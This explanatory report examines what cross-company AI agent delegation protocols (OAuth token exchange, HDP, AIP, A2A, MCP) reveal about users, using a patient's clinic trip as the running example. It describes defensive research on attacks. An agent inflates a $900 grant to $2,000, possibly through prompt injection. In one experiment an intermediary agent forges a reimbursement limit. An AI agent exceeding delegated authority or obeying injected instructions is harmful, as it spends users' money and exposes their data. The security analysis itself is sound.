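# Privacy costs of passing user identity and intent to AI agents run by other companies

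## Why an agent run by another company is told who asked and what was approved

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now search, book, buy and send messages for their users. Software that acts for people in this way is called an AI agent. An assistant seldom has everything a task requires, so it passes parts of the work to agents run by other companies, which may pass parts on again. It also tells them who the user is, what she approved, and often why she asked. The agents need some of this information to do the task. The rest serves as evidence that a person approved the request, which companies want before they spend money or change records for an unfamiliar program. This evidence also protects the user from agents that overstep her instructions, but it reveals information about her to companies she may never have heard of.

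### Agents, tools and tokens

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an AI application to tools and data, such as a calendar, a database or a search engine. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for connecting independent agents to each other. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. Without common protocols, businesses must custom-build the connections between their agents, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. More than 150 organizations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation now hosts both standards.

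A tool, such as a currency converter, takes a structured input and returns an output, while an agent receives an assignment. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a remote agent that can negotiate the scope of a request, pause to ask for more input or authorization, and call several tools of its own. The client follows the result without needing to see any of these steps. This affects privacy because the company that sends a task cannot see what happens to the user's details after they arrive and knows only what the other company reports back. The receiving company cannot see the conversation in which the user set her limits, so it knows them only if the sender passes them on.

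To convey authority, they usually send a signed token. A token is a short digital document made up of claims, which are single statements such as a user identifier, an expiry time or a permitted operation. The issuer computes a digital signature from the content, using a private key that nobody else holds, and adds it to the token. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who issued the token and that nobody has altered it.

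### The patient's trip

A patient asks her assistant, run by company A, to book a refundable trip to a cancer clinic for at most $900. The assistant calls a software travel agent at company B, and that agent calls a hotel agent at company C. The sequence from the patient through A and B to C is a delegation chain. At each link, the calling agent sends the request to the called agent. The agents at B and C are third-party agents because companies other than A run them.

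A sets aside $300 for the train and allows B $600 for everything else. B keeps $150 for local transport and its own fee, and allows C $450 for the room.

The A2A Project's *What is A2A?* illustrates the protocol with a user who asks her assistant to plan an international trip, a task that requires separate flight and hotel agents. Parts of such chains are already in commercial use. Observer's *A.I. Is Rewriting Travel Discovery. Can Booking Platforms Keep Up?* (2026) reports that Google began in August to offer hotel booking inside its AI Mode search in the United States, with Booking.com, Expedia and hotel chains handling payment and customer service. On phones, Huawei uses A2A to link Celia, the assistant in its operating system, to agents inside apps, and the Agentic AI Foundation lists Tencent's WeChat among the first major apps to connect. By contrast, PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents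 as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own* reports that United Airlines blocks unauthorized outside agents from booking its flights, a month after JPMorgan Chase barred such agents from acting in customer accounts.

### How far the hotel agent may go

Under a caller-anchored ceiling, Company C limits B's request only by B's authority, without considering the patient. C checks that the message really comes from B and that B may make bookings of this size, perhaps because B has a trade account with a $10,000 credit line.

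Under a root-anchored ceiling, no agent in the chain may act on more authority than the user originally gave. The permitted authority is the intersection of her grant and every restriction that a later agent added. For money, that means the smallest figure:

min($900, $600, $450) = $450

The same logic covers terms that are not sums of money. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines a scope as a list of permitted resources, permitted types of action and permitted classes of data, together with combinations of actions that the agent may not carry out in one session. Joining two scopes keeps only what both permit and adds up what either forbids:

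S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (resources₁ ∩ resources₂, actions₁ ∩ actions₂, data₁ ∩ data₂, bans₁ ∪ bans₂)

If the patient permits only refundable rooms and A permits only rooms within a mile of the clinic, C may book only a room that meets both conditions. Budgets can only fall along the chain, and each agent inherits the running total of what earlier agents have used. Muruaga proves from these properties that the resources a compromised agent can reach never grow from one hop to the next. The proof relies on trusted infrastructure outside the agents to compute these narrowing limits. A single enterprise can supply that infrastructure, but three companies that only do business with one another may not share any.

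If every agent reports its authority truthfully, C would book the same $450 room under either rule. But suppose B asks C for a $2,000 suite and states that the customer approved $2,000. B may be dishonest, its software may be faulty, or an attacker may have planted an instruction in a web page that B's agent read (prompt injection). Under the caller-anchored ceiling, C makes the booking because the message really came from B and the amount is well within B's credit line. Computer security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own broad authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Under the root-anchored ceiling, C compares $2,000 with the patient's $900 limit and refuses. C can do this only if it can check her grant without relying on B, whose claim may be false.

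C can catch more false claims when it can check more links. If it can check only the patient's $900 grant, it will accept a false claim of $850. To reject that claim, C also needs A's signed restriction of $600. The $450 figure gives no protection against B, because B wrote it and can write another.

Published designs therefore verify the whole chain. In *AgentCap* (2026), the verifier works back from the last agent to the root, checking at each hop the signature, the narrowing and whether anyone has revoked the grant. It accepts the chain only if every link is valid at that moment. *InterSAGE* (2026) reduces each narrowing step to a set intersection and a signature check. Both designs reflect a requirement set out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), that the service at the end of a chain must be able to verify the path back to the original user, not just the last sub-agent. The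 paper adds that this becomes harder when the chain crosses from one organization to another. A list of participants would not be enough because, as Muruaga points out, recording a delegation chain is different from narrowing it. A token that correctly named the patient, A and B could still allow the $2,000 booking.

Common practice is closer to the caller-anchored rule. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found that under the large cloud providers' permission systems, a downstream service receives the agent's identity but not the scope that the human delegated. They also describe chains in which the final credential identifies the running software but not the user. As a counterexample, The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a purchase in which the customer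 approved a specific flight and amount, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system tied that approval to the transaction. The payment would not have gone ahead if the details had not matched, so the payment, at least, was checked against the user's own grant.

### What the check discloses

The caller-anchored rule's one merit for the patient is that C needs to know nothing about her, but it misses the false claim about the $2,000 suite. The root-anchored rule catches that claim but encourages disclosure, because the easiest way for C to check the patient's grant is to receive a copy. That copy may well include her name, the $900 and the words about the cancer clinic. An ordinary digital signature makes this worse because it covers the whole document. If A or B deletes the line about the clinic, the signature no longer verifies, so C needs the full text to check the grant. Surapani and colleagues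 list how much of the chain to expose to the service at its end among the unresolved problems of identity across organizations.

The grant bundles together four facts that C could, in principle, learn separately.

| What C might learn | In the example | What C can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | The patient's name or account number | Keep a guest record, contact her, connect this booking with others |
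| That some user authorized the request | Proof that a real customer of A approved it | Tell a genuine request from one that B made up |
| What the limits are | Refundable; at most $900 in all and $600 through B | Refuse a booking outside them |
| Why the user is asking | Treatment at a cancer clinic | Judge whether the booking fits the task; infer her illness |

C can reject the $2,000 claim with proof of authorization and of the limits. The patient's name adds nothing to that check and could not replace it, because an agent can name its user correctly and still exceed what she asked for. Surapani and colleagues point out that a login assertion, a signed statement identifying which user has logged in to a service, authenticates the user but doesn't show that she authorized the particular action.

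Sharing the limits also reduces the patient's privacy. A hotel that learns she will pay up to $600 has little reason to quote her $320. C strictly needs to know only whether its price is within the amount she approved, not the amount itself.

There is a stronger case for sharing her reason, because it has some value for security. Muruaga's system compares each action with a task that the user's side declares at the start of the session, including a written objective and the resources and actions that belong to it. In his evaluation, this comparison cut destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. But the comparison is made by a trusted gateway on the side of the enterprise that deploys the agents. The results therefore support checking actions against a declared purpose somewhere, but they are a much weaker argument for telling a hotel about a patient's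 cancer treatment, when A could make the comparison before anything leaves its own systems.

### Data that the booking needs anyway

The user cannot be completely anonymous to C. A hotel needs a guest's name and dates of stay, and perhaps a request for a step-free room, whichever ceiling applies and however little the proof of authority reveals. B's agent can still delay sharing some of these details. If it asks ten hotels for a price, all ten need the dates, but only the hotel that gets the booking needs the name.

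Under the principle of data minimization, a company should share only the personal data that the purpose requires. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the case for it simple, since nobody has a reason to collect, use or share unnecessary data. But companies tend to define their purposes broadly. The paper's example is "improving services", a purpose that almost any data will serve. A task that a user gives an agent defines the purpose more narrowly, because she has stated what she wants done.

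Even then, someone has to work out which data a request in ordinary language requires, which the same paper lists as an open problem. In the patient's case, B needs a location to search around, and a street name may work as well as the clinic's name. Mistakes are hard to undo. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that shares a user's address with a provider while making a restaurant reservation. It notes that recipients further down a chain may already have stored sensitive data, and other agents may keep acting as if consent still held.

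Leaving out the name does not fully protect a user's privacy, because the other company may still be able to tell that two requests come from the same user, a property called linkability. Suppose A replaces the patient's name with customer number 8841 when it asks C for prices. If C sees the same number on a request for a room near the clinic every three weeks, it can infer a rough treatment schedule. The first time she books under her own name, C can link that name to all the requests made under the number.

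Data minimization concerns how much data moves, while *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes that people's privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its context. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) explains that judging a flow requires specifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy simply means less sharing. On this view, the patient's name may pass to the hotel's front desk, and her diagnosis to an oncologist in confidence, without any loss of privacy. A travel company that forwards the diagnosis to a hotel as an attachment to a spending limit breaks the norms under which she disclosed it.

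Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique of the theory, says it may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. The theory suits agents well because one assistant may hold a person's medical, financial and work information at once. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that such an agent could carry information from one of these contexts into another where it does not belong. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) turns the theory's five parameters into a procedure the agent must follow before it acts. The agent labels each planned disclosure, simulates what the recipient could infer, and decides whether to proceed. For the patient's assistant, the inference step matters as much as the label, because a hotel can guess a good deal from a booking for a refundable room beside a cancer clinic.

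## What today's tokens and protocols reveal about the user

Most systems that let software act for a person build on OAuth, the framework behind the screen that asks whether an app may read someone's calendar. An authorization server checks who is asking and issues an access token. The service that receives the token reads its claims and decides what to allow. These tokens are usually JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are normally signed but not encrypted. An encrypted connection hides them from outsiders in transit, but every company that receives one can read all its claims, and so can any employee with access to logs that store it. What the hotel agent at company C can learn about the patient therefore depends on which claims the format includes and what A and B put in them.

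### The user and the agents in an OAuth token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets an agent trade one token for another that suits the next service in the chain. The exchange can produce two kinds of token. With impersonation, the new token names only the user, and the next service cannot tell the agent's request from one she made herself. With delegation, it names both the user and the agent. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends delegation, because under impersonation a company cannot tell from its logs whether the user or an agent acted. The paper also acknowledges that the trail auditors need lets companies follow a user from one service to another and build a profile of her.

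Two claims do the naming. The `sub` (subject) claim identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the `act` (actor) claim identifies the agent. When the agent passes the task on, the next token's `act` claim names the new agent and holds the old `act` claim inside it. The outermost actor is the latest caller, and the innermost is the first. For the patient's trip, C's authorization server might issue this token for B's request to the hotel agent:

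```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company-c.example",
  "aud": "https://hotel-agent.company-c.example",
  "exp": 1790813100,
  "scope": "room.book",
  "sub": "user-8841@company-a.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "travel-agent.company-b.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant.company-a.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The first four claims give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it, the expiry time and the permission. The user identifier is 8841, the customer number A uses for the patient, but an email address would be equally valid. C can also read that B's travel agent is calling and that A's assistant called B.

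The token omits the $900, the $600, the refundable condition and the clinic. The permission `room.book` covers the $2,000 suite as well as the $450 room. C receives the patient's identifier but nothing to check B's request against. Companies can add an amount through Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for structured permissions, but C can then read the amount along with everything else in the token. A could also replace 8841 with a pairwise pseudonym, an identifier that differs for each recipient. C would still recognize a returning customer but could not match her identifier with the one another hotel holds.

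*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes common rules for these claims to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. In its example, which is similar to the patient's trip, Alice authorizes an agent to book a business trip. The request passes from her employer's systems to an outside booking company and then into that company's internal services. The local authorization server issues a new token at each boundary, but Alice remains the subject of each one. Another field, `sub_profile`, can indicate whether a party is a person, an AI agent or another kind of software.

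McGuinness recommends that services handling security-sensitive requests base their decisions on the subject and the outermost actor together. A service that follows this advice needs a stable identifier for the user, because its policy specifies which agent may act for which person. Local policy or an agreement between the companies still determines whether that agent may spend $450 or $2,000. The profile also keeps earlier actors in the token by default, although they have no standard role in the decision. C would thus learn which assistant the patient uses even if its policy doesn't depend on it, which may matter a good deal if the assistant is, say, an app for cancer patients.

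Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 lacks common rules for how much of this path to disclose. Their June draft offers three levels: the full path, a subset of it, or the current actor alone. Each level has two versions, one that only declares the path and one that lets recipients verify it. At the narrowest level, C would no longer see A's assistant. But the `sub` claim keeps its ordinary meaning at every level, so disclosing less of the path hides business relationships between companies more than it hides the patient.

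### A user identifier that every internal service can read

A request that reaches C may pass through several of C's services, such as a booking system, a customer database and a billing service. Transaction tokens carry the request's context between these services. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the tokens to AI agents. Its third revision, from October 2026, is a working document, not a standard.

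In this design, an agent from outside presents its OAuth token at the company's entry point. A central token service checks it and issues a short-lived transaction token that contains the user in `sub` and a copy of the `act` claim. It also adds a new claim, `agentic_ctx`, which holds the following:

- the agent that started the chain and the agent that most recently obtained a token
- a count of the agents so far
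- optionally, the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain
- optionally, session numbers that help engineers trace a fault

When an internal agent passes the task on, it should request a replacement token. The service updates the latest agent and the count, and it may narrow the permission but never widen it. It must leave `sub` and `act` unchanged because, according to Raut, a dubious outside agent could otherwise hide behind a trusted internal one.

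Because the `sub` claim is fixed, every service on the path can read who the user is. Raut wants this so that a database deep inside the company can record which user an agent read a row for, and recommends logging `sub`, `act` and `agentic_ctx`. In the draft's example of a share purchase, the token contains Alice's email address, the ticker symbol and an order for 100 shares. The token lasts five minutes, but the log entry may last far longer. The rule that the token must never enter the language model's context window does limit exposure. The software around the model handles the token, so prompt injection cannot make the model repeat an identifier from it.

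According to Raut, the token shows only the first and latest agents, and the token service keeps the full chain in its own log. The token's `req_wl` field weakens that protection because it lists each internal program that has requested a replacement token. Anyone who holds a token issued late in the chain can therefore read much of the path.

The design serves a single trust domain, meaning a set of systems that share a security policy and a token service. It doesn't connect A, B and C. If C used it, the field for the first agent would name B, because B is the first agent to reach C's token service. A would appear only if B's OAuth token already listed A inside `act`.

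Tokens can still leave the domain, for example when an internal agent calls an outside service. Raut then requires the token service to remove the address of the company's agent directory and other internal identifiers, and asks that only the "minimum necessary context" go out. A company could read that phrase as a reason to withhold the patient's identifier, but Raut does not mention `sub` here, and the explicit instruction to remove identifiers protects the company's infrastructure.

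### Tokens that record the whole authorization

Two designs from 2026 would give C a record that the OAuth token lacks, showing what the patient allowed and what each agent did with that permission. Both disclose much more than OAuth does.

Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, puts the person, the permission and every later handover into one signed document. In abridged form, the hotel agent might receive this:

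```json
{
  "principal": { "id": "user-8841", "id_type": "opaque" },
  "scope": {
    "intent": "Refundable trip to the cancer clinic, at most $900",
    "data_classification": "confidential",
    "network_egress": true,
    "persistence": false
  },
  "chain": [
    { "seq": 1, "agent_id": "assistant.company-a.example",
      "action_summary": "Ask B for transport and a room, up to $600" },
    { "seq": 2, "agent_id": "travel-agent.company-b.example",
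      "action_summary": "Ask C for a room, up to $450" }
  ]
}
```

A root signature covers the patient's identifier and everything under `scope`. Each entry in `chain` has its own signature, which also covers the root signature and all earlier entries. If B altered the $900 or deleted A's entry, verification would fail. C can check all this offline with the issuer's public key, the session number and the current time.

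Dalugoda's paper does not try to keep token contents secret, although its threat model includes attackers who can intercept and read tokens. It advises issuers to use opaque identifiers and leave out display names. An agent may also strip the `principal` object before forwarding the token, but this invalidates the root signature, and the recipient may then keep the stripped token only for audit. C therefore can't verify the authorization without receiving the patient's identifier.

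The required `intent` field, a statement in ordinary language, is arguably a bigger problem than her identifier, and it remains when `principal` is stripped. HDP also has no field for money, so the $900 limit appears in that statement, and Dalugoda leaves each application to judge whether an action fits. C would read about the cancer clinic and still have to interpret the limit for itself. Information also flows back up the chain. In the current version, the issuer's key signs every entry, so if A issued the token, A would have to record that B approached C and would see which hotel B chose.

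*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), the Agent Identity Protocol, makes the limits machine-readable. Its invocation-bound capability tokens consist of blocks. The user, or a system acting for her, signs the first block, which sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers. Each agent that delegates adds and signs a block, naming itself and the next agent and setting narrower limits. The verifier compares each block with the previous one and rejects the token if any limit has grown. After the work, the last agent may add a block with the result and the cost.

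For the trip, C would see both earlier agents and the budgets of $900, $600 and $450. It could reject B's claim about the $2,000 suite without asking anyone, but it would also know that B had $600 to spend and that the patient would pay $900 for the whole journey.

AIP can reveal less about the user's identity than HDP. In one of Prakash's worked examples, a system with an address at a company signs the first block, and no individual is named. Company A could sign in the same way and leave the patient out. The `sub` claim in AIP's compact format names the agent that receives the authority, whereas in the OAuth designs it names the user who grants it. If the patient signed with her own key, the public key would itself be an identifier, and C could link every booking that used it.

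AIP keeps reasons less private. Every delegation block must explain the handover in a `context` field, and verifiers must reject a token if that field is empty. Prakash tested the protocol with 600 attacks of six types, and it rejected them all. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the types but missed delegation beyond the permitted depth and delegation with an empty reason. These results give little support for telling C why the patient is travelling, because the verifier checks only that the field contains something. It would accept "hotel booking" as easily as "room near the clinic during chemotherapy". The threat model also has seven adversaries, but none resembles a hotel that accepts a valid token and uses it to study the customer.

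Overhead is not much of an obstacle to either design. An AIP block adds 340 to 380 bytes, and verification took less than a millisecond even with five handovers. Dalugoda estimates that HDP would take under two milliseconds for ten handovers. The signature over the whole text remains the harder problem, which selective-disclosure formats such as Delegate SD-JWT are meant to solve.

### What A2A and MCP leave open

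A2A's first stable version was updated to 1.0.1 in May 2026, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). A2A messages have no standard place for the user's identity. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, says that an agent obtains its credentials outside the protocol and sends them with the request, separately from the message. The May 2025 specification already placed credentials in the HTTP headers and required the receiving server to authenticate every request.

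C must therefore confirm that an authorized caller sent the request, but A2A leaves open whether C also learns whom the request is for. An API key, a secret code that C issued to B, identifies only B, while the OAuth token shown above lets C read the patient's number. In either case, B's agent may write her name and diagnosis in the message itself, since a request in ordinary language can contain anything.

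*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed ten standards and guidance documents and classed both MCP and A2A as partial solutions. It describes identity as outside MCP's scope by design, and notes that A2A delegates all identity and authorization decisions to other protocols. MCP does support OAuth, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out that its authorization rules cover only the link between the client and the MCP server. The server often relies on custom software to gain access to the next service. Even the link between client and server may be unprotected in practice. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic in which all of roughly 2,000 MCP servers lacked authentication.

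MCP's June 2025 specification forbids a server from forwarding the token it received from a client. To call another service, the server must obtain a separate token. This prevents a credential meant for one company from working at another, and it lets the server omit the user's identity. But it does not guarantee privacy, because a token obtained through exchange can identify the user with the same `sub` claim.

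Both protocols are more private in theory than HDP or AIP because they carry less information, but this leaves C with no standard way to learn the patient's limit. AGNTCY also points out that neither protocol specifies what should happen when an agent needs authority it does not have.

### A limit that an intermediary could rewrite

An experiment on A2A suggests that adding the user's limit to the request isn't enough if intermediate agents can change it. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, simulated a medical reimbursement. A client program started the request, a patient agent specified what it authorized, a hospital agent validated the claim, and an insurance agent made the decision. The data were synthetic, and the participants knew the route in advance.

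The researchers added three layers of protection to plain A2A. First, each caller signed a statement about itself. Second, a record of the original authorization covered the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the insurance coverage, the treatment and the permitted action. Third, each agent signed every request it sent. All 400 legitimate runs succeeded. The researchers also tried 15 kinds of attack, including impersonation, altered amounts and repeated requests, and the system rejected 14. They repeated five of these attacks 100 times each, and every attempt failed.

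The successful attack altered the authority that the patient agent passed to the hospital, adding permission to approve the reimbursement. The relevant check compared the sequence of participants with the expected one, but not what each participant was allowed to do. The researchers tested this check in isolation, so the result does not mean that an outsider could have defeated the whole system.

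In a separate test, the hospital agent received the secret key that protected the authorization record. The agent raised the maximum from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the record's keyed hash (HMAC) and signed a new request under its own name, which the insurance agent accepted. The same key creates and checks an HMAC, so any participant that could verify the record could also forge it.

Donno and colleagues ran no attacks on plain A2A, where several of the attacks would have had nothing to alter, so their figures do not measure how often unprotected chains fail. But a recipient with no record of the €120 is even less likely to notice the €9,000 than one whose record the hospital can forge.

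One suggested remedy is to preserve the originator's signature along the chain, so that no intermediary can replace the limit. With an ordinary signature, this brings back the disclosure problem. The prototype already had a form of this problem. Its record contained only a hash of the authorization details, which reveals little by itself, but the insurance agent also had to receive the details, including the treatment, to recompute the hash. An insurer has good reason to know what treatment it is paying for, but a hotel would receive the equivalent information only because it needed it to check the proof. Full protection increased the data sent from 513 to 3,870 bytes, and the authorization record accounted for 1,897 of the additional bytes. Local processing took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network delays.

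The table compares what the last agent in the chain can read under each design.

| Design | User identifier | Earlier agents visible | Limits visible | Reason visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange, with delegation | Yes, in `sub` | Yes, if the token nests them in `act` | Broad permissions only, unless companies add more | No standard field |
| OAuth actor profile | Yes; the user remains the subject across companies | Yes, by default | Broad permissions; local policy decides the rest | No standard field |
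| Transaction Tokens for Agents | Yes, and replacement tokens cannot change it | First and latest; others partly through `req_wl` | Permissions and sometimes transaction details | No separate field, though transaction details may suggest it |
| HDP | Yes, possibly as an opaque number | All recorded agents | Yes, but a money limit appears only in free text | Yes, through the required statement of intent |
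| AIP, multi-agent format | Optional; a company's system can sign instead | All recorded agents | Yes, including every budget along the chain | Yes, a required field at each handover |
| A2A alone | Only if the credential or message includes it | The direct caller; others only if the credential or message names them | No standard field | Only if the message includes it |
| MCP alone | Only if the credential or tool input includes it | The direct client; others only if the credential or tool input names them | Permissions for the client's access to the server | Only if the tool input includes it |
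| A2A prototype by Donno and colleagues | Yes, a patient identifier | Yes | Yes, including the maximum amount | Yes, including the treatment |

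## Privacy threats built into agent protocols

Even a message without the patient's name can expose her if the protocol links it to other messages or leaves copies at every company along the chain. *Privacy Threats in MCP and A2A* (Elshout, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, traces four threats of this kind to the design of the protocols. If that is right, careful programming alone can't remove them. All four can harm a user, but the protocols are less to blame than Elshout suggests, and MCP has since dropped the feature behind one of them.

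### How the study looked for threats

Elshout used LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven. Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* describes it as by far the best-known framework for privacy threats. The name is an acronym of seven types of threat:

- **Linking:** someone can connect separate records to the same person.
- **Identifying:** someone can work out who that person is.
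- **Non-repudiation:** there is evidence that the person cannot deny or remove.
- **Detecting:** someone can infer that a record exists, or what it says, without reading it.
- **Data disclosure:** a company collects or sends more than the task needs.
- **Unawareness and unintervenability:** the person doesn't know about the processing, or cannot influence it.
- **Non-compliance:** the processing breaks legal or other rules.

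By contrast, *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two other protocols on security, where the main danger is an attacker. LINDDUN also covers what authorized recipients do, so a hotel that studies its guests' illnesses is a threat even if nobody has broken in.

The method starts with a map of data flows, which Elshout drew for a hypothetical fraud check on a card payment. The bank's agent uses MCP to query three internal databases and an outside service that screens for sanctions. It then sends a profile of the customer's behavior over A2A to an agent at the card network, which returns a risk score. If the result is unclear, a second agent at the bank passes the case to a human analyst. The map has 18 flows, of which ten use MCP, four use A2A and four use neither.

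Elshout sorted the flows into nine groups and assessed each for six types of threat, leaving out non-compliance because it requires legal analysis. The study's 54 threat entries are the combinations of group and threat type, not 54 separate flaws, and some are rated low. Elshout rated 18 critical and 19 high, then described eight of these 37 in detail, preferring threats specific to the protocols. Seven experts assessed the eight in interviews in May 2026. In the table, "qualified" means that an expert accepted the threat but added conditions or suggested a different priority.

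| Threat | Main cause, according to Elshout | Priority | Confirmed | Qualified | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A session identifier links database queries | MCP | High | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| One agent assembles a full profile | MCP | Critical | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Both companies keep a record of the exchange | A2A | Critical | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The next agent receives the full task context | A2A | High | 2 | 5 | 0 |
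| Identity data goes to an outside screening service | Partly MCP | Critical | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| The card network re-identifies a nameless profile | Partly A2A | Critical | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| The customer doesn't know about the processing | Fraud detection itself | Critical | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| The customer cannot inspect or contest it | Fraud detection itself | Critical | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The experts confirmed the four protocol-inherent threats outright in 9 of 28 judgments, compared with 8 of 14 for the two threats that Elshout attributes only partly to the protocols. These counts don't support Elshout's claim that the protocol-inherent threats received the broadest confirmation.

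The panel is also weak evidence. Most of its members came through Avanade, the consultancy that sponsored Elshout's thesis. Only two were familiar with MCP and A2A, and three were not familiar with them at all. They responded to a prepared list, which Elshout acknowledges makes agreement more likely. The case for the four threats therefore rests mainly on Elshout's reading of the March 2025 MCP specification and the A2A 0.2.5 specification.

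### Linking through session identifiers

In the MCP version that Elshout studied, a client and a server could keep a session open across several requests, each marked with the same session identifier. When the fraud agent looks up a customer in databases that the bank deliberately keeps apart, anyone with access to the logs can use the identifier to join the lookups. One expert, who builds agents at a large Dutch bank, said the bank already issues single-use identifiers on the customer-facing side. Its staff could still link the queries through the MCP session.

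Suppose B's travel agent uses an MCP server for local searches. The agent looks for a step-free room, then a pharmacy, then a taxi to the clinic. Each request reveals little on its own, but a shared session identifier shows that one traveler needs all three.

Elshout overstates how far this linking extends. Elshout assumes one identifier across all the bank's databases, but also explains that each pair of client and server has its own session. Three separate servers would therefore receive three different identifiers. The bank could still link the lookups through its agent's logs, but two outside companies could not match a customer by comparing session identifiers.

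MCP has had no sessions since the version released on July 28, 2026. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) notes that assigning a session identifier was already optional in the previous version. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that each request now carries the protocol information a server needs to process it independently. The announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this as making large services easier to run, since any available machine can answer a request, so the privacy benefit seems to be a side effect.

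*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) replaces sessions with handles, which a server issues and the model repeats in later calls. A server can still use the handle for a half-finished booking to link the calls that include it. But the pharmacy search doesn't need the booking's handle, so a careful developer can now keep the two separate. The server could still link them if both requests carried an access token with the patient's number in `sub`.

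### A profile assembled by one agent

Elshout's second threat arises when the databases return data. The fraud agent receives the customer's name, address and date of birth from one, her transactions from another and details of her device from a third. It now holds a profile that no single database contains. MCP has no built-in way to limit how much data each response includes.

Similarly, the patient's assistant may read treatment dates in her calendar, a letter from the clinic in her email and a balance in her bank account. The trip requires only dates, a location and a budget, but the assistant would then hold a medical and financial profile, and one successful prompt injection could expose all of it.

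One expert proposed destroying such profiles after each session. Elshout replies that this limits how long the data lasts but doesn't protect it while the agent is working. The expert from the Dutch bank suggested querying one source at a time and keeping only the conclusion. The assistant could note that the patient is free from May 12 to 15 and discard the calendar before it opens her email. This fails when an agent has to compare the raw records, as it may in fraud detection. Booking a trip seldom requires such a comparison.

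Elshout argues that a stateless protocol that carried little context would largely remove the threat of aggregation. MCP is now stateless, but the assistant still receives whatever its tools return. How much data each tool returns matters more than whether the protocol is stateless, and the tool's developer decides that amount. For example, a calendar tool could return free dates instead of appointments. Aggregation is a serious risk for any agent that reads several sources, but it is a weak argument against MCP in particular.

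### Records at both companies

A2A organizes work into tasks. The called agent gives each task an identifier, and the task's messages and results are grouped under it. Both companies can keep a record of the exchange, and neither can delete the other's copy. Auditors value such records, but they are a threat under LINDDUN because the person they describe cannot delete them.

For the patient's trip, A and B would each have a record of the first request, and B and C would each have a record of the second. If she asked A to delete her data, B and C would still have their copies. If B had asked ten hotels for a price, the nine she didn't stay at might also keep her dates and her request for a step-free room.

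The version of A2A that Elshout studied lets each company decide how long to keep these records, so a hotel could delete an unsuccessful quote the next day and still comply. The description of the threat assumes that both companies keep their logs for audits. All seven experts added caveats to this threat, largely because any exchange between companies tends to leave records on both sides. One suggested keeping the task identifier and discarding the personal content, but A cannot use A2A to make B or C do this.

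### Full context is permitted, not required

An A2A message consists of text, files or structured data, and the calling agent chooses what to include. Elshout writes in the detailed analysis that A2A does not require the agent to send the full task context but does nothing to stop it from doing so. This is more accurate than the summary, which describes sending the full context as the default.

*The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about*, a privacy lawyer's June 2025 critique in Data Protection Report, quotes the specification's only line on data privacy, which tells developers to follow the applicable rules and "Minimize sensitive data transfer." The specification provides no mechanism for doing so.

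In the fraud case, the bank's agent sends everything it has gathered to the review agent, whose only job is to route the case to an analyst. The analyst then sees a complete dossier when a summary might be enough. One expert asked why Elshout had not rated this threat as critical.

A could make the same mistake by forwarding the patient's whole conversation, diagnosis included, because more context might produce a better booking. B needs only the dates, an area, the $600 limit and the conditions on the room. Since A2A lets a called agent pause and ask for more input, A could send those details first and answer questions as they arise. Developers currently have to implement this restriction themselves, but the protocol could help. In *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), an extended version of A2A substantially reduced leaks of sensitive data in prompt-injection tests.

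### Why the company boundary matters more than the protocol

Elshout concludes that privacy risk depends more on whether data leaves the company than on which protocol carries it. The ratings support this strongly for A2A, where five of the six threat types received a higher priority between companies than within one. For MCP, only two threat types received a higher priority between companies, partly because three were already rated critical inside the bank.

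However, Elshout's definition of high impact includes crossing a company boundary, so these ratings are not independent evidence. The better argument is that a bank can restrict its own staff and delete its own files, but cannot inspect or control what the card network does with a copy.

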